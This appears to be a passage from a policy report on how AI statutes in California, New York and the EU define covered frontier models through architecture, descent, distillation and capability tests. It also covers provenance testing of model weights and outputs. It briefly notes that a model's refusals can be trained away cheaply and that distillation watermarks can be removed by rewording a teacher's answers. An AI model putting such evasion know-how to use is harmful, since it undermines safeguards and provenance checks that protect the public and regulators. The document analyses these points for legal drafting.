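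Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, cite a mathematical proof that two networks can have similar representations but behave differently, and vice versa. To see what happens in real language models, they gave 800 problems in math, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 models from eight families, and used two larger models as a check. The 14 models' accuracy ranged from 24.5% to 70.9%.

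| What Usama and Chang compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Untrained models, with random weights | 0.864 |
| The same models after training | 0.612 |
| Layers before the decision point | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision point | 0.274 |
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Pairs of models giving the same answer | 0.906 |
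| Pairs of models giving different answers | 0.951 |

The decision point is the first layer where a simple statistical test of the activations can predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. The models process a question in similar ways up to that point and diverge afterwards. The most awkward result for a legal test is that the untrained models look more alike than the trained ones, even though they can't do anything useful. This suggests that CKA partly measures shared architecture. Usama and Chang found the same pattern with a different measure, the overlap between each problem's five nearest neighbors in the two models. The overlap was 59% for untrained models and 44% for trained ones, both far above the chance level of under 1%.

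In math, the models looked more alike on easy problems (a CKA of 0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). A statute that set the line at 0.8 would match or separate the same models depending on which layers and problems the examiner chose. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so frontier models might behave differently.

Test suites for these measures also give mixed results. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for the measures, contains 14 architectures, each trained from ten random starting points on seven datasets of images, text or networks of linked items. One of its tests takes the 45 pairs of models from ten training runs and checks whether the pairs that a measure rates as most similar are also the closest in accuracy or outputs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) tested its own new measures and 24 existing ones on ReSi, and describes the performance of such measures as "very task-dependent".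 A regulator comparing A with L would face a harder problem, because A and L may differ in architecture and training data as well as in their random starting points.

### Whether capable models converge

Many researchers believe that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, even if some learned from text and others from images. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging toward.

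Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence comes from model size. When a layer has many neurons and the test has few prompts, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated data. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 60-layer models this way gives 3,600 chances to find a high score by luck, and deeper models give more.

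To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle one model's prompts so that they no longer match the other's, and recalculate the score each time. They set a cutoff that exceeds nearly all of the shuffled scores, and count only the part of the real score above it. If the real score is 0.6 and the cutoff is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 afterwards. For the overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which things are most alike, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026)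 cautions that the two measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover near neighbors or the whole set.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that the correction can erase a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match across all layers. For one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, at the middle or end of the language models, the corrected CKA still rose with model size. They regard broad convergence as an open question, and think earlier studies disagreed because some measures are stricter than others. For example, two models can have the same nearest neighbors for every item but differ in the distances.

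Even the neighbor measure's results depend on how the examiner sets up the test. Adding items brings each item's ten nearest neighbors closer to it, so the two models have to match on finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues think this at least partly explains why another study found much less overlap on larger test sets. A statute would have to specify the measure, layers, prompts, number of neighbors and correction for chance.

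If the hypothesis is right, A's internal representations should resemble L's because both models are capable, and a test of representations would catch a model that an architecture clause might miss. But the regulator would be measuring ability indirectly, when it could give both models the same tasks and compare the results. A correlation of 0.85 across models of very different strength doesn't mean that two models with a high overlap are equally capable. Convergence would also weaken the test as evidence of copying, since capable models would have similar representations even if their developers had never seen each other's work.

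### What structure can still do

Architecture is easy to check, so it is useful for deciding which models to examine first. *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* (Raschka, 2026) describes a collection of 93 architecture diagrams with a tool for viewing two side by side. A regulator could keep a similar collection and require developers to file a short description of each model's architecture and tokenizer. The requirement would have to cover closed models, because outsiders can't inspect their designs. Comparing a new filing with those of the listed models would take minutes and wouldn't require running any of the models.

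A match should lead to further checks rather than directly to coverage. The screen would flag both C and D. Ability tests would then clear D, and examining C's weights would show whether it came from L. The absence of a match should not affect the decision, as A shows.

A model's structure is also evidence of where it came from, and small incidental details can be stronger evidence than the overall design. Yi-34B and Llama 2 had the same architecture because both followed public research, so the match was weak evidence that 01.AI had copied Meta's model. A shared tokenizer is stronger evidence, because a developer training from scratch can make its own, as Mistral did. If C's maker claimed to have trained it independently, but C had L's exact layer sizes and tokenizer, an examiner would have good reason to ask for the weights.

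## Descent from a listed model

If a candidate model has L's exact layer sizes and tokenizer, the next question is whether its developer made it from L. A *descent clause* covers any model made from L, whatever its design. Developers can usually tell whether such a clause applies to them, since a company normally knows if it started from someone else's weights or paid for millions of answers from someone else's model. The regulator doesn't know this and has to prove it.

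### Four kinds of descendant

A descendant of a listed model can be a copy (perhaps under a new name), a fine-tuned version, a distilled model or a *merged model*, which combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights position by position, so weights of 0.2 in one parent and 0.4 in the other become 0.3. This usually works only if both parents were fine-tuned from the same base model, because otherwise their neurons don't correspond.

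Copies, fine-tuned versions and merged models inherit weights from the parent model, so an examiner who has both models' weights can check for this. For a distilled model, the evidence is in training records, the parent model's customer logs and the distilled model's behavior. Legislators have tended to write rules for one of these two kinds of descent and neglect the other.

### SB 1047 and the "covered model derivative"

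California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model and become its developer.

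Smaller changes produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. Before releasing L, its developer would have had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and take reasonable care to prevent that harm. The duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to derivatives the developer controlled. The bill therefore relied mainly on L's developer to prevent harm from C, though the developer could only build in protections before release and couldn't recall the weights afterwards.

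The definition of a derivative included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies with changes "unrelated to fine-tuning". It also included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then $10 million buys 10^25, so the fine-tuning clause would have applied only between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations.

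Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so the bill, read literally, treated an unmodified copy of L as a derivative but not C, which is L with its refusals trained away. The legislators almost certainly didn't intend this, since they listed "removing safeguards" among the modifications that worried them. The cost condition belongs in the definition of a new covered model, where it protects small developers, and someone seems to have carried it over into the definition of a derivative.

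B was outside the definition for a different reason. The bill counts only copies of covered models as derivatives, and a student model trained on L's answers is not a copy of L.

### The one-third rule in Europe

The European Commission's guidelines (2025) treat descent differently depending on who modifies the model. Anything the original developer does to a model after its large pre-training run begins is part of the same model's lifecycle. If the developer of a listed model L fine-tunes it, the result is still L, and the existing duties continue.

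A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines give an "indicative" criterion for such a change, which is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. The word "indicative" leaves some room for other evidence. The Commission's FAQ presents the criterion more firmly, as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider.

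If a modifier cannot know or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the guidelines set the limit for a model with systemic risk at a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For L, this fallback is a twentieth of the ordinary limit of 6.7 × 10^25. A company that adds 10^25 FLOP of training to L would therefore become a provider if the developer had kept L's training compute secret, but not if the developer had published it, even though the modified model would be the same.

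The Commission prefers a relative limit because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. It also reasons that a modification above the limit could change the risks in ways the original provider couldn't foresee. The second argument is weak for C. Removing L's refusals takes little compute, and L's developer can foresee that someone will try it, but the person who does it is the one who makes the model more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* similarly argues that a compute test may miss modifications that substantially change a model's behavior using little compute. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present.

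Someone whose changes to a model cross the threshold takes on heavy duties as its new provider. If the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* presume that the modified model has it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission. The guidelines state that they are not legally binding, but they guide enforcement. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

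For merged models, the guidelines count the compute that went into all the weights being combined. They don't specify how to count training that the original models share. Suppose two models each took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly all of it in the same pre-training run. Adding the two totals gives 1.6 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold, while counting the shared run once leaves the merged model below it. Counting it once makes more sense, since the run happened only once.

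The guidelines treat distillation more leniently. Developers need not count the compute used to train the parent model. This contradicts the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, at least for distilled models. Developers must still count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including samples they discard, but generating B's training text with L takes too little compute to make much difference. Whether a rival's distilled model is covered therefore depends almost entirely on its own compute or capabilities, rather than its descent from L.

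### New York's distillation clause, element by element

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, defines a frontier model in two ways (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). The first is a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second is a model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, at a compute cost above $5 million.

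The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". *Supervised learning* means training on examples that come with the right answer, which here is supplied by the larger model.

To see how the elements work, suppose that L cost well over $100 million to train and that B has 100 billion parameters. B's developer trains it in a single run on 10 trillion tokens, including a large set of L's answers, and B ends up about as capable as L. The run takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. At $1 million per 10^24 operations, that costs $6 million. B meets every element and is a frontier model. Changing one fact at a time takes it outside the clause:

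| Element | Changed fact | Why the clause no longer applies |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher covered by the first definition | The developer uses the answers of another distilled model instead of L's | That teacher is a frontier model only under the second definition |
| Larger teacher | B has 1.2 trillion parameters | L is smaller than its student |
| Supervised learning | B writes its own answers and L only scores them | B learns from rewards, which is reinforcement learning |
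| Similar or equivalent capabilities | B learns L's style but solves far fewer problems | B is a weak imitation |
| Cost above $5 million | B trains on 8 trillion tokens | The run costs $4.8 million |

The first element stops coverage from spreading down a chain of ever weaker students, which is a good reason to have it. But it also lets a developer easily avoid coverage by training a throwaway student on L and then using that student to train the model it sells.

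The requirement of a larger teacher reflects the usual purpose of distillation, which is to get a cheaper model, but the danger doesn't depend on the teacher being larger. The act also doesn't say how to measure size, so a mixture-of-experts model could be larger than L if all its parameters count and smaller if only the ones in use do.

The supervised-learning element is the most dated. Developers now do much of their later training with reinforcement learning, in which a strong model that grades another model's answers can pass on much of its capability. A drafter could write "any training technique" instead without losing anything.

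The capability element is meant to exclude the many weak models that people train on a strong model's answers. It also adds a capability test to this descent clause, and the act didn't explain which abilities to compare or how close they had to be.

Cost is easier to check, but the act counted only the "final training run", so a developer could argue that earlier stages were separate runs. The act also didn't adjust the $5 million figure for cheaper chips. If the price of compute halved, a developer could use 10^25 FLOP, twice as much as before, and stay below $5 million.

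The clause set no minimum for how much of the teacher's output a student had to use, and it didn't require the developer to know about that use. The web is full of text that language models wrote. If A is smaller than L and its web data include some of L's answers, A's developer has used a larger model's output to train a smaller model of equal ability. A court would probably read "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" as requiring something more deliberate. A better clause would make that requirement explicit and set a minimum share or number of tokens from the teacher.

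Meeting the definition also didn't create any duties by itself. The duties applied only to a "large developer", a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was B, at $6 million, would have had no duties. It would have needed 17 such models to pass $100 million.

This is awkward because the clause was meant to keep companies like China's DeepSeek, which had reportedly used distillation, subject to New York's rules, according to Lapowsky in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. DeepSeek-V3's reported direct cost of just under $6 million would have met the $5 million test. But unless DeepSeek had spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total, its model would have met the act's definition while the company would not have been subject to the act's rules.

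### Why the clause disappeared

Governor Hochul proposed in December 2025 to replace the whole RAISE Act with California's text, which has no distillation clause. She signed the original on December 19 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Lawyers weren't sure which provisions would survive. Two weeks later, the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) still predicted that the final law would cover distilled models if the developer had more than $500 million in revenue. But the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the old article and defined a frontier model by compute alone. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026.

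Governor Hochul's public reasons were general. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote at some length in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That criticism fits the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities", but the quoted passage doesn't mention distillation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as her way of addressing that complaint by aligning the act with California's.

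Industry wanted the alignment, and Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed it as a step away from a patchwork of state rules. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, had warned that the original act would discourage open development, and noted that it also applied to distilled models. But one of Lapowsky's anonymous sources criticized the rewrite, saying, "They just let China off the hook."

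The source may have been thinking of more than distillation. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the compromise also replaced the spending test for large developers with a revenue test, and that the spending test would have covered Chinese companies with low revenue. Given the $100 million threshold, this change probably mattered more to DeepSeek than the removal of the distillation clause.

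The clause was dropped along with the rest of the text, not struck down by a court or tried and found unworkable. The state's new AI office must publish a report every year from 2028 and can use it to recommend changes to the law, so a narrower version of the clause could come back.

### Testing for inherited weights

A regulator enforcing a descent clause needs a test with a known error rate. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the best such tests for weights. The test checks whether two models started training from separate random weights, using the fact that the order of a network's hidden neurons is arbitrary.

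If one developer fine-tunes another's model, neuron 17 in the new model usually still matches neuron 17 in the old one, which it would do only by chance if the two had trained separately. The examiner measures how similar the models are neuron by neuron, then shuffles one model's neurons many times and measures again. The result is a p-value:

p = (1 + shuffled versions at least as similar as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

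If none of 999 shuffled versions is as similar as the real one, the p-value is 1/1,000. Models with separate starting points have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a result that low, whatever data the developers used, so training on the same web text can't raise the rate of false matches above that level.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every pair that shared an origin. A regulator would still have to set a strict cutoff, because comparing 210 unrelated pairs at p = 0.01 would produce about two false accusations.

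The exact guarantee depends on assumptions about the architecture and the training method, and a developer can evade the test by shuffling the neurons before release. The same paper has a second test for this case, which matches up the neurons of the two models and then checks whether different parts of the network give the same matching. It still works after shuffling, changes in architecture and even the retraining of single layers. It can also find parts taken from another model, and it showed how Meta had cut down Llama 3.1 8B to make the starting point for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. It has no mathematically exact error rate, though in experiments its results behaved as if it had one.

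Both tests require the weights of the two models being compared, so a regulator would need a legal power to inspect the weights of closed models. Neither test detects distillation. B's developer started from fresh random weights, so the correct result for B and L is "independent".

### Testing through outputs

When the suspect model is available only through a website, an examiner can send it prompts and compare its answers with L's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test of whether a suspect's answers match the supposed parent's significantly more often than unrelated models' answers do. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the models the test flagged were derived, and it flagged 80–90% of the derived models.

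A regulator using such a test could flag more unrelated models than real descendants. Suppose the test finds 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 models, 20 of them derived from L, it would flag 17 descendants and 49 models not derived from L. That is accurate enough for deciding which models' weights to inspect, but not for deciding which models are covered.

Another approach uses the order of the training data. A model tends to memorize text from late in training better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a suspect assigns higher probabilities to the parent's later training examples than to its earlier ones. If the parent's developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model should show this pattern only by chance. For more than 40 fine-tuned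 versions of open models, the p-value was around 10^−8 or lower in all but six. The examiner needs the probabilities the suspect assigns to text and the parent's training order, which L's developer has but outsiders usually don't.

Developers can also train a *fingerprint* into a model in advance, so that it gives a strange fixed reply to a secret phrase. They can then try the phrase on models they suspect are descended from it. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), such fingerprints survived a good deal of fine-tuning. Fingerprints are much less useful for detecting distillation, because someone collecting L's answers to train a student model is unlikely to type the secret phrase and collect the reply.

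A *watermark* works better for detecting distillation, because it is a slight statistical bias in all of a model's word choices and a student can pick it up. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander and colleagues (2024) could detect the watermark in an open-weight student with a p-value below 10^−5 when only 5% of the student's training text carried it. But in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that a developer can remove the watermark by rewording the teacher's answers before training or by cancelling out the bias when the student runs. The second method preserved what the student had learned. Watermarks will therefore reveal distillation less often when the developer tries to remove them.

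### Why similar mistakes prove little

Shared mistakes don't show that one model descends from another, because unrelated models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%.

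Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that corrects for accuracy and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Shared training data probably explains part of this, and misleading questions or wrong answer keys may also contribute.

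Suppose that 90% of models distilled from L share at least 70% of its errors, and that 30% of independent models of equal ability do too. If the regulator initially put the chance that A came from L at 10%, finding this overlap in A would raise it to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. If only 1% of independent models shared that many errors, the same finding would raise it to 91%.

An examiner therefore has to compare the suspect model with other models as capable as L, and there may be only a few. The evidence is weakest for models like A, where a regulator would most want it.

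### The Pangu dispute

In 2025, Huawei and an anonymous group disputed whether a Huawei model was built from one made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and there was no agreed test to settle the question. At the end of June, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Within days, the group, which called itself HonestAGI, posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B.

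HonestAGI measured how spread out the attention weights were in each layer of the two models and compared how this changed from the first layer to the last. The correlation was 0.927, which the group called extraordinary. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that Pangu was the product of further training on another company's model, and said its developers had followed the license terms for the open-source code they used.

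HonestAGI's method reduces billions of weights to a few curves with one point per layer, and unrelated models with similar designs and training methods may well have similar curves. A correlation of 0.927 therefore doesn't mean a 92.7% chance of copying. To interpret it, an examiner has to know how often independent models score that high, and comparing a limited set of other models gives only a rough idea. One advantage of the method is that shuffling the neurons doesn't change the spread of the weights. But both companies had published their weights, so a neuron-level test like Zhu's second one was possible and would have provided much better evidence.

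If Huawei had done what HonestAGI alleged, it would have expanded a small model into one about five times as large. RAISE's distillation clause would not have applied, because it required the student model to be smaller, and a developer could dispute whether the result was "a copy" under SB 1047. A descent clause should therefore cover any model that started from all or part of a listed model's weights, whatever its final size.

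### Distillation accusations in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month OpenAI told a House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had been bypassing OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

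Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses, account metadata and information from other companies, not on comparing models, so errors that models share don't undermine it. If the attribution is right, this evidence can establish who asked the questions, but not which model was trained on the answers or how much difference they made. At a guess of 1,000 tokens per exchange, 13 million exchanges would yield 13 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would yield 150 million. L was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller amounts could still matter, because well-chosen answers are far more useful for training than average web text.

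DeepSeek had replied to an earlier version of the charge. Its researchers told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, which would have included text written by AI models. Outsiders can't easily check this account. Any developer could also answer evidence from outputs by saying that its model learned from AI-written text on the web, and for many developers that would be true.

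A law could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring each developer to keep a list of the models whose outputs it deliberately used in training, and roughly how many tokens came from each. A regulator could then compare the list with the teacher's logs. A developer that deliberately trained on L's outputs but left L off its list would be making a false statement, which is easier to prove than how much one model influenced another.

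### The five models under a descent clause

A well-drafted descent clause covers C. An examiner with both sets of weights could prove C's origin with a very low risk of error, even if C's maker had shuffled the neurons. The remaining difficulty is deciding who is responsible. SB 1047 would have put duties on L's developer, the EU's one-third rule exempts C's maker, and RAISE's spending test would have exempted it too, so none of the three would have put duties on the person who removed the safeguards.

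The clause also covers B, as long as the clause doesn't depend on the teacher's size or the training technique. Proving B's origin is harder than proving C's and will usually take records or logs. If B is much weaker than L, there is little reason to cover it, so the clause still needs some test of ability.

A is outside the clause, and should be if descent is the standard, because its developer took nothing from L except what was already on the web. D is also outside, since it shares L's design but none of its weights. Whether E is covered depends on its history. If its developer fine-tuned a small distilled version of L to find software flaws, or trained E on L's analyses of such flaws, a clause about the origin of that one skill covers it. If the developer started from an unrelated model and used its own data, the clause doesn't apply, even though E is just as dangerous.

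## Capability clauses in AI law

Model A is as capable as L but took less compute and was not derived from it, so neither a well-counted compute threshold nor a descent clause covers it. A *capability clause* would, because it covers any model that performs about as well as those already covered. The California Senate passed a bill containing one in May 2024, but the Assembly removed the clause that summer. The EU's AI Act contains another, which is in force. California's clause compared new models with those of a fixed year, while the EU's compares them with the most advanced models at the time.

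### SB 1047's performance clause

The Senate voted on SB 1047 on May 21, 2024 (Orrick, 2024). *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reproduces that version's two definitions of a covered model. The first set a threshold of 10^26 operations. The second covered a model trained with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Performance was to be judged by "benchmarks commonly used" to measure the general performance of leading models. The drafters wanted to keep the bill from becoming outdated as developers learned to get the same results with less compute.

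It is easy to mistake this for a test of results. Read closely, it depends on whether the amount of compute was large enough to make such results a reasonable expectation. That makes it a compute threshold that falls by itself. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then t years after 2024 the threshold is:

10^26 / g^t

| Year | Threshold if g = 2.2 | Threshold if g = 10 (Ho's best guess) |
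|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 2025 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2026 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 2027 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 10^23 |

Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin* (2024) put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $100 million. At that price, a training run at the 2027 threshold would cost $9.4 million in one column and $100,000 in the other. A university department could afford the second, and the drafters had no way of knowing which of the two thresholds they were enacting.

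The reference year caused a different problem, because no model was known to have passed 10^26 operations in 2024. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a website supporting the bill, acknowledged that such models would be much more powerful than any that existed then. A developer would therefore have had to extrapolate from smaller models to compare a planned model with one that nobody had built. Even if several such models had existed, the most wastefully trained one could have set the standard, because the clause required similarity only to "an" AI model of that kind. A drafter can avoid both problems by naming a released model and publishing its scores.

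An earlier version of SB 1047's capability clause covered models with "similar performance capabilities", without "or greater", so read literally, it excluded a clearly better model that used less compute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records in a footnote that the words "in 2024" had stayed in the definition by mistake and that the bill's author had agreed to remove them, but the version the Senate passed in May still includes them. Without a date, developers could have argued that the capability threshold rises every year, because a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2027 will be better than one trained with the same amount in 2024.

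The developer had to form this expectation before training, because the bill's duties began then. Under the March version, the developer of a covered model had to decide whether it could rule out certain hazardous capabilities, and certify the answer under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't rule them out, it needed safeguards in place before training, including a way to shut the model down completely. The committee's analysis describes some protection for a developer that made an honest mistake about hazardous capabilities, but none for an honest mistake about whether the bill applied to it. Fines could be up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For A, whose compute would cost about $50 million at Foley & Lardner's price, those maximums would be about $5 million and $15 million.

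"Reasonably" made this an objective standard, so a developer could not avoid the clause by declining to make a forecast. But it is unclear what a reasonable forecaster should know. A's developer has better methods than its rivals and may have kept them secret. Someone who knew those methods would expect A to match L, but someone who knew only the amount of compute might not. The clause also arguably does not cover a model whose capabilities nobody could reasonably have expected, even after tests prove them.

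B raises a similar doubt because its ability comes from L's answers rather than from how much compute its developer used. E is outside the clause because commonly used benchmarks of general performance would not detect its one strong skill. D could fall within the clause despite being much weaker than L, because the clause compares it with a model from 2024, and L may be far better than that model.

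### From a capability test to a cost floor

Opponents argued that SB 1047 would stifle innovation, and the Assembly amended it several times. By July 3 the performance clause was gone, and a covered model had to have used more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. (The final bill also covered some expensively fine-tuned versions of covered models.) The two main definitions differ in one small word:

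May 2024: compute above 10^26 OR expected performance of a 2024 model above 10^26

Final bill: compute above 10^26 AND cost above $100 million

The change replaced an alternative condition, which could only add models to the definition, with an additional one, which could only remove them. This made little difference at first, because 10^26 operations cost about $100 million. But compute gets cheaper. If its price halves every two years, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and 4 × 10^26 in 2028. A developer who repeated L's training run in 2028 would pay $50 million and be outside the law, although the run used twice the threshold. The amount of compute a model needed to be covered would have fallen each year under the May definition but risen under the final one.

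The final bill let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027 but, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, not the dollar amounts. If the agency had lowered the threshold to 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill still would not have covered A, because A's $50 million training run was below the dollar minimum.

Still, a developer can work out both compute and cost before training, and the bill based cost on the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as reasonably assessed by the developer. The cost floor also fulfilled a promise supporters had made on their website, that models within the bill's scope would cost more than $100 million to train. They had also said there that the bill covered "other models with similar capabilities", but the two statements could not both be true once efficiency improved. The Assembly kept the first and dropped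 the second, which protected small developers but removed the only provision that would have covered a highly capable model that was cheap to train.

### The EU's definition

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model is in that class if it has *high-impact capabilities*, which Article 3(64) and Recital 111 in the preamble both define as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Because of the words "or exceed", the definition also covers more capable models, which California's first draft left out.

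A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is not presumed to meet this definition, but it can still meet it. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the definition, or after it becomes known that the model will (European Commission, *Article 52*). Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to build a model with L's ability while L is still among the most advanced. Once tests show that the model matches L, the developer has two weeks to report it. The same applies to B. E probably remains outside, because the chapter applies only to general-purpose models.

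The presumption also covers many models that the definition does not. Dozens of models exceed 10^25 FLOP, and they cannot all match the most advanced models. D, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, plainly does not match them. Its developer must still notify the Commission, but may argue that D "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, D stays in the class.

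Such an argument looks hard to win. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the criteria are qualitative, the developer must supply the evidence, and the Commission keeps wide discretion over whether a model matches "the most advanced models". A developer also can't succeed just by showing that its safeguards reduce the risk. In the Fable and Mythos case, that would mean comparing the underlying model and ignoring the classifiers around it. This is sensible for a rule about which models deserve attention, since a developer or thief can remove a classifier without changing what the model can do.

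The definition doesn't specify how close a match has to be. Article 51 allows the Commission to add benchmarks and indicators, but the July 2026 text contains no score or list of tests. It is therefore unclear whether a model that equals the leaders in mathematics but trails them in coding "matches" them. The Commission has been collecting advice on this. The Joint Research Centre's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) describes six reports by outside experts on how to categorize models and decide when they might pose systemic risks.

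### Designation for equivalent capabilities or impact

The Commission can also designate a model under Article 51(1)(b) if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in the definition. The word "impact" widens the clause considerably, since a model a year behind the leaders in capability could still qualify if hundreds of millions of people use it.

*Legal Considerations* counts seven criteria in Annex XIII, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and the number of users. Recital 111 gives further examples, such as the kinds of input and output a model handles, how autonomously it can act and which tools it can use. The Commission makes an "overall assessment", and it can amend the criteria. The criteria combine evidence that structural, capability and market-size tests would use, without assigning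 weights. This lets the Commission include an unusual model, but a developer can't calculate from the criteria whether its model qualifies.

Article 51 and Recital 111 also use different reference models. Article 51 compares a candidate with the most advanced models, while Recital 111 compares it with models "captured by the set threshold", meaning those above 10^25 FLOP. If a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP performed exactly like D, it would match a model above the threshold, and so meet the recital's wording, but it would be far behind the most advanced models, and so fail the article's. The article is the operative text and should prevail, but a Commission that wanted to designate the smaller model could cite the recital.

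A panel of independent scientists can start the process by sending a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. According to the Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must set out the facts and reasons and identify a contact at the company. The Commission can then use its investigative powers, though it doesn't have to designate the model. Alerts help with a weakness of any capability clause, which is that a regulator has to notice a small developer's model before it can compare it with anything.

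Designation can also end. After six months the developer may ask for a reassessment, giving objective, detailed and new reasons, and if the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 3 in half a year. The appearance of better models since the designation would seem to be a good new reason. But Article 52 gives this right only to developers of designated models, so it contains no equivalent way out for a model that was covered through the compute presumption and then fell behind.

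### The record up to December 2026

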